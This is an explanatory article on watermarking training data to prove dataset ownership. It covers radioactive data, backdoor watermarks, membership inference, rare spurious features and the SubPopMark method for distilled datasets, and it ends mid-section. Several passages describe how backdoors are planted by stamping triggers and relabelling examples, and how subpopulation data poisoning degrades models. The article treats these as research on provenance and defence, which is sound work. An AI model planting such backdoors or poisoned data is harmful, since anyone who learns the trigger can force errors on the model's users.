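# Watermarking training data with marked subpopulations, and the trace they leave in a model's confidence

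## What a data watermark is and what its owner can observe

A data watermark is a small alteration that a dataset's owner makes to some of its examples before anyone else has access to them. The alteration, or mark, might be a faint pattern laid over a photograph or a slight change in the wording of a text. A model trained on the marked examples tends to respond a little differently to inputs with the mark than to inputs without it. The owner, who knows the mark, can send marked inputs to a finished model and judge from its answers whether the model's trainer used the data.

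Data owners have practical reasons to check whether a model was trained on their data. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Did You Train on My Dataset?* that ImageNet (labelled photographs) and IMDB (film reviews) are open to academic use only. Sites such as Yelp forbid companies to scrape their pages for commercial models. In *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs*, Wenger, Li and colleagues (2022) begin with a private individual who posts selfies and suspects that a facial recognition service was trained on them. Lawsuits such as Getty Images v. Stability AI raise the same question, and Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) ask in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* what evidence a claimant could show a judge. In all these cases the owner has access only to the finished model, usually through an interface, and never sees the training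 set.

An ordinary image watermark does little to show that a model was trained on the image. It identifies copies of the image, but the trainer publishes a model and keeps the images private, as *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) observes. Training also tends to discard patterns that don't help the model classify, according to *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020). A mark for training data therefore has to be something the model will learn.

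### Who controls what

The owner controls the content of some examples, and only until the trainer collects them. The trainer controls nearly everything else: the other training data, the type of model, the training procedure, and what the interface reveals.

A data owner may or may not control the labels. The publisher of a complete labelled dataset sets them, and could even falsify a few on purpose. The person with the selfies has no such control. In the setting of Wenger and colleagues, the trainer assigns the labels, and the owner does not know which other labels exist. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar position for language models. Alice, the data owner, may rewrite her documents before Bob trains on them. In the strictest version of the problem, she has neither the computing power to train models for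 comparison nor a hidden stock of similar documents to calibrate her test against.

After training, the owner typically has black-box access to the model, meaning she can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the parameters. Li and colleagues distinguish interfaces that return a probability for every label from those that return only the most probable label. The difference matters a good deal because many marks shift the probabilities without changing which label is most probable.

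### Scores, probabilities and what training rewards

A classifier first computes a score for each possible label. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* gives the example of a picture with three possible labels, scored 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are about 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, so the probabilities are about 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

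Training adjusts the parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −log 0.10, or about 2.30. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the correct one (1 for the true label, 0 for the rest). When the true label is chicken, the slopes are 0.21 for cat, −0.31 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. A training step moves the scores in the opposite direction, raising the chicken score and lowering the other two.

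The loss keeps falling after the model's answer is correct. Raising the probability of "chicken" from 0.69 to 0.95 doesn't change the answer, but it cuts the loss from 0.37 to 0.05. Training therefore keeps rewarding any feature that raises the true label's probability, even if the model doesn't need it to answer correctly.

A model's confidence in a label is the probability it gives to that label. "Confidence" alone can refer to the probability of the top label, the true label or a label that the owner has tied to a mark. The top label and the true label are the same only when the model is right.

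### Subpopulations, natural and made

Inputs in the same class usually vary. The class "dog", for example, includes puppies, dogs in snow and dogs asleep on sofas. Each such group is a subpopulation, which *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) defines as a subset of the possible inputs. Models tend to do better on subpopulations that appeared in their training data than on others of the same class. SubPopMark, the watermark that Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *From Compression to Accountability*, relies on that tendency.

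A mark creates a subpopulation artificially: dogs with a certain faint pattern, say. Two quantities describe it. The marking share, r, is the fraction of examples that carry the mark, and it means little until one knows the fraction of what. In a dataset of ten equal classes, marking 10% of one class marks 1% of the whole. The mark strength, b, is how heavily the owner blends the mark into an example. For an image x and a pattern t, a common recipe is

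x′ = (1 − b)·x + b·t

so that at b = 0.2 the pattern supplies a fifth of each pixel's value. Raising either quantity generally makes the mark easier for a model to learn and easier for a trainer to notice.

### Three traces a mark can leave

Suppose the chicken picture above carries a mark, and the model has learned to add something to one score whenever the mark is present. How much the model adds, and to which score, determines what the owner will see.

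| Effect of the mark on the scores | Cat | Chicken (true) | Dog | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean input) | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.10 | Chicken |
| Chicken + 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.07 | Chicken |
| Dog + 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.16 | Chicken |
| Dog + 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.58 | Dog |

Adding half a point to the score for chicken, the true label, makes the model more confident in that label. SubPopMark aims to leave this trace, which doesn't harm the model's user because it makes the model slightly better on marked inputs. If the model already gives the true label 0.99, its confidence has almost no room to rise.

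If the mark adds half a point to the dog score for a picture of a chicken, the model becomes more confident in dog but still predicts chicken. Wenger and colleagues use this trace. If the trainer gave the marked images one label, adding the mark to a picture of something else should slightly raise the model's confidence in that label. The shift may be hard to detect in a single image, so they look for it across many pairs of clean and marked inputs.

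The last row shows a changed decision, which a backdoor causes. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer, the target label, when the input contains a secret pattern, the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The usual way to plant a backdoor is to stamp the trigger on a few training examples and relabel them all with the target.

An owner can detect a changed decision even through an interface that returns only labels. But the trigger puts the model's users at risk, because anyone who discovers it can force errors at will. Liang and colleagues object to backdoor watermarks for this reason.

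### Why membership inference is not enough

Membership inference, an older way to test whether a model learned from given data, needs no mark. It uses a model's behaviour to decide whether a particular example was in its training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained "shadow" models to imitate the target model on data they controlled. Because they knew which examples each shadow model had seen, they could train a classifier to tell a model's outputs on those examples from its outputs on new ones. They then applied the classifier to the target. Its median accuracy was 94% on models built by Google's service and 74% on models built by Amazon's, with 10,000 retail records as training data.

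However, average accuracy is a poor guide to whether an accusation is sound. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these attacks often flag unseen neighbours of a training example as members too. They argue that the attacks can identify a subpopulation the model has memorised, but cannot reliably determine which examples in it the trainer used.

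If a model recognises dog photographs, the owner of some unmarked ones can't conclude that it trained on hers, because thousands of similar photographs exist elsewhere. The owner of a marked subpopulation only needs to show that the model recognises the subpopulation, provided the mark is secret and distinctive enough that nobody else's examples carry it. If she drew the mark at random from many candidates, she can also compare the model's confidence on it with its confidence on the candidates she did not use, since there is no reason to expect a model that never trained on the mark to favour it.

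The owner uses a statistical test. Its null hypothesis, the assumption the owner tries to reject, is that the trainer did not use the marked data. To reject it, the owner needs to know how a model would behave if it had not been trained on that data.

The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, not the probability that the trainer didn't use the marked data. When Sablayrolles and colleagues ran their detector on two public models trained without marked data, they got p-values of 0.15 and 0.51. Neither is unusual, since p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there is no mark to detect.

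A false positive is a verdict that a model was trained on the marked data when it was not, and the false positive rate is how often a procedure gives that verdict for models that were not trained on the data. An owner who accuses whenever p falls below 0.01 should falsely accuse one innocent trainer in a hundred, provided her p-values are valid. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue for judging membership inference by how many true members it finds at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did badly by that measure. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can bound membership inference's false positive rate for a large commercial model, because outsiders cannot retrain the model without the disputed data. They consider marked data one of the sound alternatives.

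Marking data does not make the membership test more sensitive. In fine-tuning experiments on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that conventional membership scores were nearly perfect in most settings, and that watermarks matched them only where the model had seen enough marked text. But the conventional scores relied on calibration samples or a pool of comparable models, which an outside owner may well lack. A watermark needs neither, but the owner has to add it before releasing the data, so it cannot help with data that is already out.

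### The first dataset marks

Radioactive data, introduced by Sablayrolles and colleagues, is one of two methods from 2020 that shaped much of the later work. An image classifier typically converts a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, then scores each class by comparing the features with that class's weight vector. The data's owner picks a random direction u in feature space for each class and alters the pixels of that class's images, almost invisibly, so that their features shift towards u. The labels stay correct. Training on these images tilts the class's weight vector towards u as well.

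To test a suspect model, the owner measures the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and u. If the trainer never used the marked images, u is a random direction, and with d features the cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/d. The cosine's exact distribution is known, so the owner can compute a p-value from it. A network trained from scratch has a different feature space, so the owner first uses clean images to fit a linear map between that space and the one in which u is defined.

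On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, the headline result was a p-value below 10⁻⁴ at r = 1% of the whole dataset. The result depended on the network, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁷ for ResNet-50 and about 0.007 for VGG-16 at the same share.

All of this requires the model's weights. With black-box access, the owner can only check whether the model's loss is lower on marked images than on clean ones, which amounts to higher confidence in the true label. This test needed r to be about 20% of the dataset. Below that, the models still did better on clean images. An owner who can make unlimited queries and see all the probabilities can instead train a copy on the suspect model's outputs and examine the copy's weights, which worked from r = 2%.

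In a smaller trial in the same paper, the researchers blended a random (Gaussian) noise pattern into images of a class without changing the labels. The trained model was more confident on images with the pattern in about 90% of cases. But any Gaussian noise had the same effect, so the rise in confidence could not show that the trainer had used their particular pattern.

In *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) changed the labels instead. They stamped a trigger, either a small white square or a black line, on 5% of the training images and gave all of those images one target label. Their datasets were CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points. The trained models assigned the target label to between 74% and 99.5% of marked test images, depending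 on the model, the dataset and the trigger.

For verification, Li and colleagues compared the target label's probability on 100 test images with and without the trigger, and used a paired t-test to check that the average rise exceeded 0.5. The test succeeded in all 100 repetitions for every model. The method needed only black-box access and a quarter of the share of marked data that radioactive data had needed. Li and colleagues reported detection rates only for models trained on marked data, so the false positive rate remains unmeasured.

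Later work mostly tried to keep the strong signal and drop the false labels, which a trainer can find by routine data cleaning. Tang and colleagues marked only images that already belonged to the target class, and added tiny perturbations that spoil the normal features so that the model has to rely on the trigger. This reduced the share of marked data to 1%, but the result is still a backdoor. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Li, Wang and colleagues, cites a follow-up evaluation of radioactive data that found it strong in black-box tests and weaker with access to the weights when there were few classes or few examples per class, nearly the reverse of the original result.

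## Why training on marked examples raises confidence on marked inputs

Suppose the owner of a photo collection marks some of the dog photos and no others. In the training data, the mark then predicts the label "dog" perfectly, although it has nothing to do with dogs. A spurious feature is one that correlates with a label in the training data but has no real bearing on it. Snow is a common example. A model may treat snow as a sign of wolves if the wolves in its training pictures are standing in snow.

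The effect of a mark is easiest to see in a model that has one adjustable number for it. Let m be 1 when an image carries the mark and 0 when it doesn't, and let a weight w connect the mark to the dog score:

dog score = score from ordinary features + w·m

Ordinary features are things like ears and fur. A real network has no single weight reserved for the mark, but assuming one lets us calculate how w changes the probabilities and see why training increases w.

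### One weight, two signals

The odds of a label are its probability divided by the total probability of all other labels, p/(1 − p). Softmax makes each label's probability proportional to e raised to its score, so adding w to the "dog" score multiplies the odds of "dog" by e^w.

If a model gives a picture of a cat a dog probability of 0.01, the odds are 1 to 99. If adding the mark raises that probability to 0.10, the odds become 1 to 9, which is 11 times as high, so e^w = 11 and w is about 2.4. Adding the same mark to a blurry picture of a dog that the model already calls a dog with probability 0.60 raises the odds from 1.5 to 16.5 and the probability to 0.94.

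| Dog probability without the mark | With the mark (w ≈ 2.4) | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

The first row is the wrong-label signal that Wenger and colleagues look for, and the row that starts at 0.60 is the true-label signal that SubPopMark uses. In this model a single learned weight produces both signals, and the owner's choice of test images determines which one she sees.

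A mark that helps the model recognize dogs can therefore also make it misclassify cats. Suppose the model gives a picture 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for everything else. With the dog mark added, the probabilities become 0.15, 0.83 and about 0.03, and the model calls the cat a dog. This can happen even if the training labels are correct. Whether it does depends on how large w has become and how close the decision was without the mark.

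A real network could behave differently because it can learn combinations of features. If it learned to raise the dog score only when the mark appears with dog-like features, the owner would see higher confidence on marked dogs but no change on marked cats. Experiments are needed to measure how closely the two signals are correlated in practice.

### What pushes the weight up

For a marked picture of a dog, the slope of the loss with respect to w is −(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability for "dog". A training step therefore raises w in proportion to 1 − p. Averaged over the whole dataset, one step changes w by

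step size × r × (average of 1 − p over the marked examples)

where r is the marking share of the whole dataset. Clean examples drop out because m is 0 for them.

If the model gives the correct label of a marked picture a probability of 0.60, training on that picture raises w by 0.40 units. If the probability is 0.99, w rises by only 0.01, so it takes forty such pictures to match the first. The model therefore learns the mark best from pictures whose ordinary features, such as ears and fur, don't already make it nearly certain of the correct label.

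At the start of training, the model can't yet use ordinary features to tell the labels apart. With ten labels, it gives each a probability of about 0.10, so every marked picture pushes the mark's weight w up with a force of about 0.90, however easy the picture will later be to classify. The mark therefore gains some weight even on an easy dataset. The push then shrinks as p, the probability of the correct label, rises, which happens partly because w has grown.

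If the mark enters the model at strength b instead of 1, it adds w·b to the score, and each training update to w is also b times as large. Early in training, the added score is therefore roughly proportional to b², so a mark twice as strong has about four times the effect.

Most trainers also add a small penalty on large weights. A penalty of (λ/2)·w² pulls w toward zero by λ·w at each step, so w settles where λ·w equals r times the average remaining error. With λ = 0.0005 and r = 1% of the whole dataset, w can stay at 2.4 only if the marked examples keep an average error of 0.12. At r = 0.1%, w can't reach 2 even if the model gets every marked example completely wrong. These figures aren't predictions, because they depend on how a network scales its features, but the trade-off between marked share, remaining error and penalty should hold more widely.

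### Why clean inputs barely change

On a clean input m is 0, so w adds nothing to any score, and the mark can affect clean inputs only indirectly. Once the mark helps the model predict the label on marked pictures, those pictures change the weights for ordinary dog features, such as ears and fur, less than they otherwise would. But if one dog picture in a hundred carries the mark, and the marked pictures are otherwise typical, those weights lose at most about a hundredth of the update they would have received from dog pictures.

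If the mark is common, the model may learn it at the expense of the real features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that early training favours a spurious feature over the real one if the spurious feature is strong and frequent enough. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network that has to learn a nonlinear rule from data that also contain a simpler spurious feature, and finds that the spurious feature eventually suppresses the real one. Neither result concerns rare features, but both suggest a reason, besides the risk of discovery, to keep the share of marked examples low.

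### SubPopMark's own argument

Liang and colleagues arrive at the same prediction by reasoning about the data distribution instead of the weights. Their method protects a distilled dataset, a small synthetic dataset made so that models trained on it perform much like models trained on the large original. The owner replaces a share r of its images with marked versions and keeps the labels. A reference model trains on the unmarked version, and an infringing model trains on the marked one. The argument then has four steps:

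1. A classifier with enough capacity, trained to convergence with cross-entropy, gives each label roughly its true probability for the input, P(y | x).
2. A model's confidence is the probability of its top label.
3. On clean inputs, a small share of correctly labelled marked examples hardly changes P(y | x), so the two models are about equally confident.
4. On marked inputs, the infringing model's data favour the correct label more strongly than the reference model's data do, so the infringing model is more confident.

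The trouble is in the last step. Liang and colleagues write the infringing model's probabilities on marked inputs as

P_mark(y | x) = (P_syn(y | x) \ P_S(y | x)) ∪ P_M(y | x)

where "syn" stands for the unmarked dataset, S for the images the owner took out and M for their marked versions. The symbols \ and ∪ remove members from a set and merge two sets. Conditional probabilities are numbers, so the equation has no definite meaning.

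What they need is a weighted average. If the owner picks the images to mark at random, then

P_mark(y | x) = (1 − q)·P_syn(y | x) + q·P_M(y | x)

where q is the probability that a training example that looks like x came from the marked part. Suppose r is 1% and x is a thousand times as common among marked examples as among unmarked ones. Then q is 0.01 × 1000 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 1000), or about 0.91. So even a small marking share can dominate the model's answer on marked inputs, because clean data contain almost nothing that looks like them. On clean inputs q is close to 0, which gives step 3.

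This fixes the equation, but the conclusion still requires P_M(y | x) to be larger than P_syn(y | x), which Liang and colleagues don't prove. They introduce that inequality with "we expect" and, a few lines later, refer to the result "as proved above".

Whether the inequality holds depends on the mark. If the owner put the same pattern on every class, it would carry no information about the label, and a marked dog would be no easier to recognise as a dog than a clean one. SubPopMark has a separate marker for each class, and each marked test image carries the marker of its true class. The inequality is therefore plausible, but because the marker is a hint about the label, as in the simple model. Liang and colleagues instead describe the effect as familiarity with a subpopulation, which would be more benign. If the markers act as hints, the model's prediction for a cat carrying the dog marker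 should shift towards "dog", as in the example above.

The argument also doesn't establish how confident the reference model will be on marked inputs. Step 1 describes how a classifier behaves where it has training data, and the reference model was trained on nothing that looks like a marked input. Its confidence might drop, or a faint pattern might have no effect. It is also unsafe to assume that a model trained on a distilled dataset converges to the true probabilities, since the dataset may hold only ten images per class. The learning-pressure argument, by contrast, applies to any number of examples.

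Finally, the inequality concerns confidence in the true label, while the conclusion concerns confidence in the top label, and these can move in opposite directions. Suppose the reference model gives a marked picture of a dog 0.25 for dog, 0.70 for wolf and 0.05 for everything else. If the infringing model triples the odds of dog, it gives about 0.50 for dog and 0.47 for wolf. Its confidence in the true label has doubled, but its top-label confidence has fallen from 0.70 to 0.50. The conclusion is safe only where the reference model already ranked the true label first. In its experiments, SubPopMark measures a third quantity, accuracy on marked and clean test sets, which changes only when the true label becomes or stops being the top label.

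### Do networks learn features this rare?

The simple model assumes that a network will learn the mark during training. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how few marked examples are enough for this. They cite a case from earlier work in which a face dataset contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The trained classifier gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to pictures of anyone against a pink background.

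To reproduce this in a controlled experiment, they added a fixed pattern to a few training images from one class without changing the labels. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10, each with 50,000 or 60,000 training images. Some patterns were small shapes, and others were random noise over the whole image. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often the probability of the target class rose by more than 0.10, which is one divided by the number of classes.

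For the strongest noise pattern, that count rose significantly between zero and three marked examples in all six combinations of dataset and target class. In some cases a single marked example among 60,000 was enough. Patterns spread over many pixels generally had a larger effect than small ones. The CIFAR-10 models learned the patterns even though their training procedure shifted the images at random.

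Clean accuracy changed little across the models, whether they were trained on no marked examples or several thousand. It stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10. The range was wider on Fashion-MNIST, from 85.9% to 90.3%.

It took more marked examples to change a model's decisions than to change its probabilities. Yang and colleagues put the pattern on test images from other classes. The stronger patterns lowered accuracy even in models that had never trained on them, because they degraded the image. Training on marked examples began to lower accuracy further only at around 10 to 100 examples.

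Natural features can have the same effect. In a dataset of about 56,000 photographs with labelled contexts such as "autumn" or "water", Yang and colleagues removed one context from the training images, then put back a few examples, all from one class. Putting back ten examples significantly changed the predictions in five of nine trials.

They also solved a simplified version of the problem exactly. It has two classes, a linear model and squared error in place of cross-entropy. For a small share r of the whole dataset, their equations give

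rise in the target score ≈ e · u / (1 + u), with u = r·s² / (v + λ)

Here e is the error that ordinary features leave, s is the size of the mark, v is the random variation in the inputs along the mark's direction, and λ is the penalty on large weights. (The paper's printed solution has the size of the mark in two places where the equations give the size of the ordinary feature, apparently by mistake.) The share, the squared strength and the leftover error appear just as they do in the cross-entropy argument. The mark can correct at most the error that ordinary features leave.

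If s²/v is 500 and the penalty is negligible, a share of 0.01% closes about 5% of the gap, 0.2% closes half of it and 1% closes about 83%. Yang and colleagues call this steep start a phase transition, although the curve is smooth. They don't claim that the formula carries over to neural networks. The formula does suggest that a larger penalty on weights and random noise on the inputs would each weaken the effect. Both did so in their networks without much loss of accuracy, though neither removed it completely.

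### Memorising the long tail

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers an explanation for why a training method tuned for accuracy would fit even three images in 60,000. Each class is a mixture of many subpopulations, a few common and a long tail of rare ones, so a training set of n examples will contain many subpopulations just once. Some of these single examples are outliers that will never matter again. Others come from subpopulations that each make up about 1/n of all inputs, and together these account for a substantial part of the test data. One example isn't enough to tell which kind it is, so the learner does best to fit them all.

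Feldman calculates how much a learner's error rises if it doesn't fit examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation. In one case, there are 50,000 subpopulations, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the training set has 50,000 examples. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten classes, a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

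Feldman defines the memorisation of an example as the probability that the trained model labels it correctly, minus that probability when the example is left out of training. A marked image with a correct label may hardly count as memorised. If models that never saw a certain marked dog still call it a dog 95% of the time, its memorisation can't exceed 0.05. Feldman's theory explains why networks need the ability to learn rare features, but it doesn't imply that they will learn a mark on an easy picture. This is consistent with the training pressure of 1 − p, which is small when the model already gives the correct label a high probability p.

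A watermark also depends on what Feldman calls coupling, the assumption that a model's prediction on one member of a subpopulation is correlated with its predictions on the others. Without coupling, a model could memorise the owner's marked images but not respond to the same mark on new images. Feldman shows that some simple learners have this property and argues that deep networks probably do too.

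Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of models on random 70% subsets of standard image datasets and comparing the models that had seen a given example with those that hadn't. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing those examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6. They also found 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, whose accuracy depended noticeably on particular memorised training images. For 1,298 of them, it depended on just one, usually a very similar picture. This is fairly direct evidence for coupling, at least between near neighbours.

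The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that studies of language tasks also support the theory, but that it is unclear how well the theoretical settings describe more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the idea and suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of rare features. An owner relies on a similar effect when she adds the mark to a test image that never carried it in training.

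### Which groups leave a large trace

The best measurements of how strongly a model responds to a small group come from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants bad training data to damage a model. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, divided datasets into groups of similar examples. For one group at a time, they added one wrongly labelled example for each example already in the group, then measured how far accuracy fell inside and outside the group. The table gives the average fall, in percentage points, for the five groups that suffered most.

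| Dataset | Inside the group, small model | Inside the group, large model | Outside, small model | Outside, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.7 | 61.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 13.2 | 38.5 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| IMDB | 2.9 | 12.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The effects stayed mostly inside the group, as the simple model would suggest, and they were larger in the larger models. For UTKFace, though, both models are the same network, and the small version trains only its last layer. The IMDB models differ in a similar way. So these rows show the effect of letting training change more of the network, which fits another result from Feldman and Zhang. When they retrained only a network's last layer, they could no longer detect the memorised examples, and they concluded that most memorisation happens in the deeper layers.

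The effect also varied a good deal between groups. On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues formed one set of groups from raw pixels and another from the network's late-layer features. The five worst-hit groups lost an average of 18.7 points in the pixel set and 32.7 in the feature set. A network seems to respond most to groups it already represents as distinct.

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 experiments of this kind and found that the effect of model size depends on the size of the group. In every model, accuracy hardly changed on the smallest groups and changed a lot on large ones. The models differed most on the groups in between. For example, accuracy on one group of 314 online comments fell by 2 points in the smallest language model and by 82 points in a larger one.

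This seems to conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, who needed only one to three examples and found that networks with more parameters don't always learn a rare pattern more easily. Differences between the experiments probably explain much of the gap. Yang's marked images all share an identical and often strong pattern, whereas comments on the same theme share only a few words. Gupta and colleagues also counted changed decisions, which take more evidence than a shift in probability, and their wrong labels had to outweigh correct ones. A watermark is closer to Yang's case, but its labels are correct. Ordinary features already help the model predict a correct label, so learning the mark can reduce the error by less than it could with a wrong label. The sizes of these poisoning effects therefore don't carry over to watermarks.

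*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* measured, for thousands of groups in linear models, how much planted data it took to make the model misclassify half the group. In one dataset with well-separated classes, the amount ranged from about 5% of the training set to almost 36%. The difference could be predicted from how much a model's overall loss on the clean data must rise before it can treat the group differently, but not from the group's size or the model's accuracy or loss on it. For a mark that resembles nothing in the clean data, that rise should be close to zero. If the mark looks like an ordinary texture, clean images with the same texture but other labels will push w back down.

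## SubPopMark: how its markers are made, placed and read

SubPopMark marks a subpopulation of a distilled dataset, which may contain only a few hundred images. It adds a faint pattern to some of these images, using a different pattern for each class. The owner later adds the same patterns to ordinary test images and checks whether a suspect model classifies those images unusually well.

### What a distilled dataset is

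Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, compressed MNIST's 60,000 training images into ten synthetic images, one per digit. A network trained on those ten images recognised 94% of test digits, compared with 99% for a network trained on the full set. To reach 94%, the network had to start from the exact weights the images were designed for. Networks with unknown random starting weights recognised 80% after training on 100 synthetic images.

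The method treats the pixels of the synthetic images as adjustable numbers. If a network starts with weights θ₀, one training step on the synthetic images x̃ gives

θ₁ = θ₀ − η·∇ℓ(x̃, θ₀)

where ℓ is the loss and η is the step size. Wang and colleagues then measure the new network's loss on real data, calculate how that loss would change with each synthetic pixel, and adjust the pixels to lower it. Nothing in this procedure requires the images to look like digits, and many of them look like random noise.

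Later methods give the synthetic images a different target. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, adjust the images until they push a network's weights in the same direction as real data would. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, train networks on the real data and save the weights after every pass. They then start a student network from one set of saved weights, train it briefly on the synthetic images, and adjust the images to bring its final weights closer to those that training on the real data reached later. With 50 images per class, or 1% of CIFAR-10, this method reached 71.6% accuracy, against 84.8% for the full data.

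On larger problems, distilled data are a poorer substitute for the full dataset. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods on ImageNet, using 50 images per class and ordinary labels. The best method reached 38.5% accuracy, against 62.5% for the full dataset. The other four did worse than 50 real photographs per class picked at random, which gave 28.5%.

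Liang and colleagues give three reasons why someone might own a distilled dataset but not the data behind it: distillation takes a lot of computing, the data's owner may have paid another company to do it, and that company may keep its method secret. Privacy is another possible reason. In the scheme of *Low-Level Dataset Distillation for Medical Image Enhancement* (2025), outside users receive the distilled images but not the patients' scans. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation, points out that this reduces exposure but doesn't guarantee privacy. Liu, Chen and Gu add that distilled data are commercially valuable because they cut the cost of storage and training. Distilled data are also very easy to copy.

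SubPopMark therefore assumes that the owner has the synthetic images, their labels and nothing else from the distillation. She can't redo the distillation with marked photographs, so she has to mark the synthetic images themselves. She also needs some ordinary labelled test images to read the mark later. These are public for CIFAR-10 but might be hard to get for private medical scans.

### Making the shared marker

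Every copy of the dataset carries the first of SubPopMark's two markers, which Liang and colleagues call the copyright verification marker. This shared marker consists of one pattern δₖ for each class k, with the same dimensions as an image. The owner selects each image with probability r and adds the pattern for its class:

x̃′ = x̃ + δ_y

Here y is the image's label, which stays the same. Unlike the blending recipe (1 − b)·x + b·t, this formula has no setting for mark strength. The strength depends on how large the numbers in δ turn out to be, and an optimisation procedure determines those:

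1. Fill every pattern with Gaussian random noise and choose the images to mark.
2. Train a surrogate model, a small classifier that stands in for whatever a trainer might build, on the marked and unmarked images together. Keep the patterns fixed during this step.
3. Freeze the surrogate and adjust the patterns to lower the marker loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The alternation matters because each side affects the other. The surrogate learns from the current patterns, and the patterns then adapt to what the surrogate has learned. In step 2 the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. In step 3 it is the sum of four terms:

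| Term in the marker loss | Effect of lowering it |
|---|---|
| Negative log of the surrogate's probability for the correct label of the marked image | The pattern makes the correct label more probable |
| Cosine similarity between the features of the clean and marked images | The two images look less alike to a feature encoder |
| Sum of the squared pixel changes, ‖δ_y‖² | The pattern becomes fainter |
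| 1 − MS-SSIM, where MS-SSIM is a standard score for structural similarity at several scales | The marked image keeps its visible structure |

The second term uses features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, whose weights stay frozen. This term is meant to make the marked images a distinct group. The last two terms work against it, since the easiest way to satisfy them is to have no pattern. So the optimisation has to find changes that are small in pixels but large in CLIP's features.

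Liang and colleagues add the terms without weights, so the terms differ greatly in size at the start. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the squares of noise with variance 1 sum to about 3,072, while cosine similarity can change by at most 2. If the code sums the squares as the formula does, the optimisation first shrinks the noise drastically, and the other terms matter only once the noise is faint.

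The paper presents the first term as a safeguard that keeps the marked image consistent with its label, so that the marker doesn't become a backdoor. Lowering this term also changes the dog pattern in whatever way raises the surrogate's confidence in "dog", so the pattern picks up features that the surrogate already associates with dogs, or will soon learn to.

An earlier method used almost the same procedure for the opposite purpose. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) tried to make personal photographs useless for training. In one version, they added the same noise pattern to every image in a class, x′ = x + δ_y, and alternated between training a model and adjusting the noise to lower the model's loss. When the whole CIFAR-10 training set carried such noise, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from about 95% to 16%, because it had learned to classify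 images mostly by their noise. Even random noise had a similar effect later in training, as long as each class had its own pattern. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the explicit correlation between noise and label.

SubPopMark avoids that damage by marking only a share of the images, so a model still needs ordinary features for the rest. The smallest share it compares is 10% of the distilled set, or about one marked image per class when each class has ten images. If images were selected independently, a given class would have no marked image about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), compared with about 0.5% of the time with 50 images per class. The pattern for a class without marked images would never develop beyond its starting noise, because the marker loss is calculated only on marked images. An owner can prevent this by selecting the same number of images from each class, though the paper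 doesn't say whether its code does so.

### A different marker for each user

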